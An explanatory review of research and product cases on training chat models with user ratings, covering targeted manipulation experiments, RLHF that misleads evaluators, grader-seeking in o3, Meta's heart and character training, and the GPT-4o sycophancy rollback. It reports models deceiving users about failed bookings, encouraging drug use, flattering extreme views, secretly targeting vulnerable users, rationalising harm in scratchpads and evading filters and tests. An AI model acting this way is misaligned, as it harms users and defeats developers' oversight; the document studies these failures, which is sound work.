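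### Training on simulated thumbs

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model that Meta had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model took the user's point of view and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, and discarded the rest. They then updated the model with KTO, which learns from single labelled replies, and started the next round with the updated model. Most runs used 160 conversations per environment in each round, which gave ten examples of each kind. Training continued until the ratings stopped rising.

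The researchers first tried asking the simulated users for a thumbs up or thumbs down, but the language models playing those users were very bad at giving feedback only occasionally, as people do. Instead, they used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability a rating model gave each one. If the model gives a 60 per cent probability to a score of 8 and 40 per cent to a 9, the rating is 8.4, so even a slight improvement in a reply can change which conversations rank highest.

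Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 starting prompts for 28 variants of four environments. No prompt appeared twice in training, so the trained model couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

| Environment | Variants | Starting prompts | What tends to earn a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12, including gambling, smoking and theft | 76,800 | From gameable users, support for a harmful wish; from others, honest and compassionate advice |
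| Booking help | 4: flights, hotels, restaurants, events | 12,800 | News that the booking has gone through |
| Advice on risky actions | 8, including gambling and skipping medication | 25,600 | Advice after which the user takes the risk and enjoys it |
| Political questions | 4: liberal, conservative, socialist, alt-right | 12,800 | Agreement with the view implied by the question |

In the booking environment, the tool always returns an error that the user can't see. In the environment on risky actions, the user is undecided, and another model estimates how likely they are to go ahead after reading the advice. If they go ahead, they report a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.

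### What the model learned

In the first experiments, all the simulated users were gameable. Before training, the model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because the method finds new behaviour only by random sampling, and the highest-rated replies often went directly against the model's safety training.

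| Environment | Average rating before training | Average rating after training | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 4.30 | 8.61 | Encourage the harmful wish |
| Booking help | 2.91 | 8.28 | Hide the failed booking |
| Advice on risky actions | 8.35 | 9.50 | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 6.76 | 9.62 | Agree with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose wondered about taking heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained model called it "a great idea to take a small hit". When a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked about selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets, the model called the plan clever and suggested how to hide it.

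When helping users with bookings, the model usually got a poor rating if it honestly reported an error. It learned three ways to avoid this: claiming that the booking had succeeded, casting doubt on whether the user should book at all, or carrying on as if it had never called the tool. In one example, it confirmed a table for two at a rooftop restaurant even though the error message included an instruction not to provide false information.

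When the user was undecided about a risk, the model could raise its later ratings by changing what the user did. In one conversation, a simulated transplant patient asked whether it was safe to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The model replied that patients know their own bodies best and that one missed dose probably wouldn't matter much. The patient skipped it and reported feeling liberated. Ratings in this environment rose by only 1.15 points because they were already high, so a company that watched only the ratings would have seen a modest improvement.

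The model was already quite sycophantic, and training in the political environment mostly amplified this. After training, it agreed with users however extreme their views were. It praised Stalin for crushing dissent when asked whether change sometimes requires violence.

Some of these habits carried over to environments the model had not been trained in. The model trained to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings, where its average rating was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the original model. The model trained on therapy talk scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the model trained on those questions. Training on bookings had little effect on ratings in the other environments.

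The therapy model also did very badly with users who wanted honest advice, whose average rating fell from 6.79 to 1.42. If the training population had included such users, their ratings would have penalised indiscriminate encouragement, so the next experiments tested what happens when they are the majority.

### When 2 per cent of users are gameable

Targeting a gameable minority increases a model's reward only if the model can tell who belongs to it. Williams and colleagues tested this in therapy conversations with mixed populations of gameable and non-gameable users. Each prompt included a memory that described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

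Even when only 2 per cent of users gave ratings that could be gamed, the model learned to harm those users while behaving appropriately with the rest. The researchers showed this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. In one version, the notes described him as receptive to feedback, and the model praised his honesty and asked what lay behind the anger. In the other, the notes described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, and the model told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should shout more often.

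The average rating rose from 4.3 to 6.5 among gameable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. In a population where 2 per cent of users are gameable, the overall average rises from about 6.74 to 7.13, and almost nine-tenths of that gain comes from the users whom the model treats well. A developer would see a real improvement for most people and could easily miss the harm to gameable users.

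Williams and colleagues report that the targeting showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users fell. However, it appears to have been less thorough when those users were rare. Their ratings rose by 2.2 points when 2 per cent of users were gameable, compared with 4.3 points when everyone was.

A note calling someone gullible is an unusually clear cue, and reviewers of the paper suggested further tests without it. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the model more careful.

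They then removed the notes altogether. The model learned quickly when the users' opening messages differed clearly. When the differences were subtle, it had trouble after one message but did better after a second exchange. Even when the opening messages were identical, it learned harmful behaviour by using what users said next, though it often misjudged them. When the opening messages differed subtly or not at all, about 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users.

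These follow-up tests show that the cue a model uses to identify gameable users need not relate to vulnerability, so removing words such as "gullible" from a user's profile would not be enough to prevent targeting. But half the users in all these tests were gameable. Williams and colleagues recognise that, at that share, encouraging a harmful wish can increase the average reward even when the model is unsure whom it is talking to. The tests therefore don't show that a model could identify gameable users from faint hints if they made up only 2 per cent of users.

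In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (2024), Micah Carroll, who led the study with Marcus Williams, pointed out that developers can't hide from a model the weaknesses that all users share, such as not seeing a tool's output. The model learns about these from the ratings, even without a user profile.

### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful behaviour by mixing safety examples into every round of training. The examples came from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They had little effect, even when they made up 75 per cent of the training data. A likely reason is that the safety examples came from other conversations, so they taught the model to refuse a stranger's dangerous request while the ratings still taught it to encourage the chef.

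The researchers had more success with a filter. GPT-4o-mini checked the highest-rated conversations and vetoed any it classified as harmful, which kept them out of the thumbs-up examples. One version used a general instruction to look for harm, and another used a written set of principles. A stricter version scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed everything above 2. Another used the vetoed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and the benefits of strict scoring and thumbs-down examples did not add up when the two were combined.

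In booking help, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. The booking tool returned an error. The original model reported a technical problem, and the model trained on unfiltered ratings invented the dates and price of a pass. The model trained with the filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning that the tool had failed.

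The filter missed this even though its input included the error message and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see the message and that hiding errors counted as deception. Carroll compares the problem to "whack a mole". Removing one tactic leaves the reward for misleading people in place, so training can produce a less obvious tactic, and it isn't clear that repeating the process leads to a good result.

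Filtering failed in a different way in therapy talk and on political questions. The judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained. Suppose a smoker gets two acceptable replies. One sympathises and offers a plan for quitting, and the other sympathises at greater length and mentions how much cigarettes help him concentrate. If he rates the second higher, training makes the model a little more favourable to smoking. If the slightly worse reply regularly gets the better rating, then over many rounds the model can go further than any single example did. In one such run, the model told a lorry driver that smoking was indeed a necessary tool for his job.

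### Tests that missed the change

Developers normally test a model before releasing it. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through three public tests. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much its feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the third, a toxicity test, the model completes a sentence 25 times, and the score is the chance that at least one completion is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

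| Model | Shift in quiz accuracy | Shift in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

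The tests detected some of the effects of training. Training on therapy talk or political questions increased the effect of users' suggestions on quiz accuracy by half or more. When a user suggested a wrong answer, for example, the original model's accuracy fell by 8 percentage points and the therapy model's by 15. But the model that lied about bookings scored exactly as it had before training, since none of the tests involves a tool that can fail. The model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users scored slightly better than the original.

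Williams and colleagues compare this targeted behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this one arose from ordinary training on ratings. The trigger was a note about a dependent user, which a standard test is unlikely to contain.

Adding safety data gave the most misleading result. It lowered the scores on all three tests without reducing the harm in therapy conversations, so a developer choosing between these models by test score would have picked a harmful one as the safest. Running a judge model over conversations like those used in training works better when the harm is obvious, but only the developer has those conversations, and the judge often missed the subtler steering in booking help and in advice on risky actions.

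### How the models justified their advice

Some chat models write out their reasoning before they answer, which could help a developer notice manipulation. Williams and colleagues gave a private scratchpad to a therapy model that had been trained without one, and told it to keep asking itself why it wanted to achieve its goals. In training, 10 per cent of the model's users had been gameable.

In its reasoning, the model mostly presented harmful advice as good for the user. One user, Pedro, was three days off methamphetamine and feared losing his job if he couldn't stay awake. In its scratchpad, the model set out to help him keep the job, called the drug the only way, and planned to leave out the negative consequences. When the notes described Pedro as open to other ways of handling stress, the same model planned to help him stay off the drug.

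Williams and colleagues then tried to make the harmful advice impossible to justify. The notes said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die in agony if he took methamphetamine, and that he had never wanted to take it. Of the 20 replies they generated, only one advised him against it. In some replies, the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong. In another, it reversed the facts and reasoned that he would die unless he took the drug. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether it was ever excusable to recommend substance use, it said no.

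They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning), by analogy with the way people construct reasons for what they already want to do. A developer who searched the scratchpad for malicious plans would find some, but would more often find a caring explanation for terrible advice. The instructions may have contributed, because the reasoning was short and vague without such insistent prompting.

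The model trained on ratings without a filter also stopped inventing successful bookings when it could reason in a scratchpad first. It still did not mention the error, and in one scratchpad it reasoned that "Mentioning the error is not helpful."

### How much can simulated users show?

The first experiments in therapy talk can fairly be criticised for building in their result, since the researchers told the simulated gameable users to reward validation and the model then learned to validate them. This criticism applies less to the other findings, because nobody told the model to look for the 2 per cent, to switch from lying to discouraging people, or to learn harmful advice from conversations that had passed a filter.

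Williams and colleagues respond that some real users plausibly do rate this way. Some like validation or can't yet see a reply's faults, and a few may deliberately reward harmful replies. If a model can target a small group, it matters little that most people would never rate like the simulated users.

The scenarios are also artificial. Real booking tools usually work, and someone who arrives at a restaurant without a reservation will complain. Real gamblers often lose on their first evening. The researchers say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, and that measuring how often it does would require experiments in real use. Their experiments support that limited claim, but a company can't use them to estimate how likely the problem is in its own product.

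The main experiments also used the simulated ratings as the only reward, whereas Meta combined hearts with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Competing rewards might have held back the worst behaviour, and adding safety examples to the data does not test whether they would. Real ratings can still do damage as one signal among several, as OpenAI found with a sycophantic update to GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025.

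Llama-3-8B-Instruct is also small and, by late-2026 standards, old. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour rose substantially in these models too, although the researchers had spent less time adjusting the training settings. Another method, which trained models only on the best conversations, gave similar results more slowly and less reliably. The effect is therefore not limited to one model or to KTO. However, the published margins of error cover variation between conversations, not between repeats of the same training run.

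They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. That is plausible, but when they trained over conversations of up to ten steps, the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two. A more capable model might make better inferences about its users, but its safety training might also be harder to undo.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies manipulation with real people, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures how readily models use manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change as a result. Applying these measures to the same model before and after training on user ratings would test the simulated findings much more directly.

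### Real evaluators, wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training can make a model better at misleading real people. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual practice of training a model on a reward learned from human judgements, using two tasks whose answers they could check. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

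For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on public votes in Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest of the available tests. Their evaluators checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average. The reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

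Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students judged the models' work from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. Training had barely changed how often the models were correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate before and after | Wrong answers approved before and after |
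|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 18.3 points higher |

The evaluators had an error rate of 58.5 per cent on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a different mix of easy and hard questions.

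The models had become more persuasive. In the reading task, they selected or invented supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activations. It had almost perfectly recognised a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

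These evaluators approved wrong work because its faults had become harder to see. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, since they had no personal stake in the answers. Williams and colleagues consider the results a conservative estimate of what could happen with ordinary users, about whom a model often knows more. The comparison isn't exact, because Wen and colleagues did not train the models on their evaluators' ratings, and a user with an hour to spare might catch more errors. But the findings answer part of the objection to simulated users, because the evaluators were real people paid to be accurate.

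### From pleasing users to pleasing the grader

Training on any reward can lead a model to pursue good scores more generally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it thinks its grader rewards. The graders are automated, so the experiments don't involve user ratings.

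Good behaviour alone doesn't show whether a model follows its developers or its grader, because both usually favour the same behaviour. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents instead of a simple instruction because a capable model might recognise the instruction as a test.

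Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking their promise to a supervisor to be honest. Late in training, the copy whose documents described the grader as rewarding completion broke the promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy whose documents described it as rewarding honesty. For a version from earlier in training, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

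The 87 per cent figure was close to the late model's rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents had not made an honest model dishonest. The model became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents said that its developers preferred task completion. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed style preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, over those of users or developers. When the documents described conflicting preferences between users and developers, with no grader involved, the results changed little over the run.

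Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing the information about the grader in the documents shifted the ordinary model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

The models in Williams and colleagues' experiments could have learned their tactics by repeating what had scored well, without any general idea of a rater. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may likewise rely on simple habits that satisfy users in ordinary chat, yet reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. If a developer penalises flattery, a simple habit may weaken, but a reward-seeking model may learn only that this grader dislikes flattery, and keep flattering when it expects a different grader.

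## What has happened in deployed chat products?

Meta and OpenAI have described three cases in which they trained chat products partly on real users' feedback. In each, a metric the developers relied on went up while something else they cared about got worse.

### An early attempt to keep users chatting

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these chatbots more engaging. For each message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, a small reward model scored them, and the user saw the one with the highest score. The company used this method instead of reinforcement learning. The reward model had learned mainly from engagement signals, such as whether users carried on after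 a reply and whether they pressed a button to get a different one.

The company tried three versions of the reward model on new users for 30 days and compared them with the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
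| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, although the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points. People continue a conversation for many reasons, but asking for another reply is a fairly clear sign that they were dissatisfied with the first.

The app also asked for star ratings on 5 per cent of replies, and 84.3 per cent of these ratings were the maximum of four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length (a rise of 1.2 per cent, plus or minus 2.5 points). One that predicted ratings of three stars or more raised it by 9.8 per cent, which suggests that most of the information was in the few low ratings.

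Conversations became up to 70 per cent longer in tests. Irvine and colleagues treated engagement and entertainment as the purpose of a social chatbot, so they didn't test whether the longer conversations benefited users. Their measure, conversation length, also depended on more than what the replies said, since an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

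Two years later, Meta used an explicit user rating, the heart, in reinforcement learning. Before training with their heart predictor, Han and colleagues tested whether it could forecast how often users would give hearts. They used it to score replies to the same 10,000 prompts from ten earlier models, none of which had been trained to earn hearts. The models' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested those models on real users.

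They then trained three models that differed only in the weight on hearts and randomly assigned users to them. Each model answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on helpfulness, safety and hearts | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
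| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

This is the best evidence from any deployed product that training on ratings changes a model, because random assignment and matched training rule out most other explanations. Some of the smaller differences could still come from chance variation between training runs.

The reward model stayed fairly accurate on models trained to score highly on it, although such training can make a predictor fail even if it works on ordinary models. Its average score rose by about 18 per cent for the moderate model and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, and both figures are within the margins of error of the live results. Real users did leave more hearts, so the training had not just exploited mistakes in the reward model.

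Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate model and 16 per cent for the aggressive one, but percentages mean little on a scale with no natural zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the aggressive model's gap of 0.25 points means that a typical baseline reply would beat one of its typical replies about 56 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent for the moderate model. Han and colleagues write that the models maintained helpfulness and safety, which is a generous reading of the aggressive model's results. Optimising for hearts also conflicted directly with safety, because users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one, and the heart predictor sometimes gave valid refusals low scores.

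The models trained on hearts became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The user was usually satisfied before the goodbye, but training rewarded it as if it had caused the satisfaction. The aggressive model overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed several lines of gibberish, it said goodbye after each one. Another high-scoring reply answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat.

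These goodbyes were the most visible reward hacking, but they can explain only a little of the rise in hearts. The baseline got about 1,000 hearts per million replies, and the aggressive model got about 1,280. The aggressive model said "bye" in roughly 21,000 more replies per million. If those replies earned hearts at twice the usual rate, as in the training data, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts.

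Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, since the gains were largest in role play, relationship support and companionship. It is harder to say whether this was gaming, because a cheerful reply may better serve someone who wants company. But the heart predictor was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it did little to reward accuracy.

Han and colleagues addressed this by using a smaller weight. They considered the resulting moderate model a healthy balance and saw no repetitive goodbyes in it, though its replies contained "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline's. For future work, they suggested rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. This would avoid rewarding repeated goodbyes to a confused user but could still reward a friendly goodbye at the end of a conversation.

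### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

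For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and reconstructed the decision to release the ChatGPT update. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

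The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that this team had set up a channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off and worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the company released the model because users in the tests had liked it, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

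The other tests were unlikely to catch the problem. The offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, while the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the release process measured it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

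The A/B test wasn't an independent check on training either. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings should do well on that test whether or not it has become more useful. The complaints after the release came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Praise that seems pleasant in one chat can also look absurd when thousands of people compare theirs online. For example, when one user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

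Average ratings could also have hidden harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if all of them had disliked a version of the model, average approval would barely have changed. They might also have approved of it more, as the gameable minority did in the laboratory experiments.

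### How much did thumbs contribute?

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In the second, published on 2 May, it said the update had included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among them a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI thought that together they might have made the model sycophantic. It believed the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

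An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to this. Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes raises the flattering reply's score by 0.08. After any one change, the candid reply is still ahead by 0.12, so training still favours candour, but after all three the flattering reply is ahead by 0.04. A developer who tested each change separately would see no reversal. Removing any one of the three would put the candid reply ahead again, so calling one of them the sole cause would be misleading.

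Unlike Meta, OpenAI gave no comparison of models trained with and without the new reward. It called its diagnosis an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a narrower explanation. They report that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Outsiders can't tell from either account how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs ratings.

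OpenAI restored the March version, known internally as GG, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included that version when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. If the thumbs reward arrived with the April update, as OpenAI's second explanation says, it can't account for the sycophancy in March.

Another kind of user rating might explain the sycophancy in the March version. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. OpenAI called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept relying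 on these choices in later updates, even though some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. This is consistent with the sycophancy but doesn't prove that the comparisons caused it.

Linking particular cases of harm to the ratings is harder still. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. A California judge later consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, attempted suicides, breakdowns and a killing, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. HH was ChatGPT's default for only a few days, whereas these conversations took place over months and with several versions. The cases are good reason to take the risks of validation by a chatbot seriously, but we can't tell from them what would have happened to the same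 people if OpenAI had trained its models without user ratings.

### What OpenAI changed

In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction in collecting and using feedback. It also promised to train against sycophancy more directly, let more people test models before release, and give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The second explanation was mainly about release decisions. OpenAI would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests were positive. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, consider a trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

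The changes to release decisions address the failure more directly than the promise about long-term satisfaction does. HH had also done well on how often users came back each day, which is a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. To be much use, a longer-term measure would have to record what people thought of the advice after they had seen how it turned out. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

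GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back more against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that only 0.1 per cent of users were still choosing the model on any given day. That figure understates its appeal, because most users no longer had the option.

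Commercial pressure to please users continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In a December memo, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism interpreted this as a decision to pursue engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy, but the phrase could also mean using ratings more carefully.

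### Version 12 of Meta's characters

The third case is Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions. Meta tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by April 2025. The main reward came from annotators' engagement rankings. Additional rewards came from models that predicted users' behaviour, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the chat.

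Meta judged each release by a seven-day A/B test with two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days, or other periods, on which people used the characters. Engagement depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at all. Depth can rise just because casual users leave, but breadth would then fall. Seven of the eight released versions improved on the one before. Version 11, for example, raised breadth by 4.5 per cent and depth by 18.2 per cent.

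Version 12 was the exception. In its A/B test, breadth barely changed (+0.05 per cent) and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Before release, Meta had used reward models to compare its replies with those of version 11. The new replies scored higher 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50 to 65 per cent, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on conversations from internal testers.

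Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The result is closer to the example of the padded answer than to that of the flattered traveller, because the score rose while people used the product less. It isn't clear evidence against user ratings in particular, since the main reward came from annotators and Nie and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the user signals separately.

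The share of replies containing emojis had also jumped in versions 11 and 12. Meta later judged this a fault and corrected it in subsequent versions, but could not have detected it from engagement alone, because version 11 was one of the most successful releases. The reward was not always the cause of such changes in style. In a separate experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, and the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

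### Why Meta stopped training directly on thumbs

In a small study, the predictors for thumbs-up and continuation mostly agreed with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these user signals unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

| Bias | What happens in the data | What the predictor comes to favour |
|---|---|---|
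| Delayed feedback | Users ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer | Long answers over questions |
| Ending bias | Users give a thumbs-up as the chat ends, amid thanks and good-night wishes | Flattery and farewells |
| Uneven ratios | Some uses, such as romantic role play, have a different balance of positive and negative ratings from others, such as image requests | Certain kinds of conversation, whatever the quality of the reply |
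| Confounding context | Users' earlier messages already show whether they are satisfied | Replies to users who were already happy |

The ending bias also produced the goodbyes in the heart experiment, so two teams at Meta found the same problem with different ratings and different products. Nie and colleagues also linked it to the sycophancy in ChatGPT.

A model can exploit the first two biases in a single reply, by answering at length or by adding a compliment and a farewell. The other two do less damage when training compares several replies to the same message, because the topic and the user's mood affect all the replies' scores equally. They matter more when a developer compares scores across conversations. Meta had a similar problem with its main reward model when it looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores. It got four times too many role-play and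 romantic prompts, partly because long conversations scored lower.

After version 12, Meta stopped using the thumbs-up and continuation predictors as direct rewards. It still used them to help rank candidate replies when selecting training examples, so users' ratings continued to influence the model, but less directly. Meta also set a limit on how often the reward model scored a new version's replies above the old version's: no more than 65 per cent of the time, and ideally about 60 per cent. It treated a large gap between the results on user and internal conversations as another warning sign. Meta kept to these limits for versions 13 to 15, and engagement rose again. Version 14 raised the breadth of engagement by 8.8 per cent and its depth by 11.2 per cent.

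The 65 per cent ceiling is a rule of thumb based on a few successes and one clear failure. Like a KL penalty whose reference model moves each round, it limits each step but not the total change. If each of eight new versions beat the previous one 60 per cent of the time under one fixed reward model, the Bradley–Terry model implies that the last would beat the original about 96 per cent of the time. In practice Meta retrained its reward models along the way, which should correct some errors but would also carry forward any change in people's preferences.

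Engagement remained Meta's goal throughout. Meta called version 12 a failure because people used it less, and would probably have called it a success if the same replies had kept them chatting for longer. The ceiling therefore guards against an unreliable reward model reducing engagement, which protects users only where their interests coincide with higher engagement.

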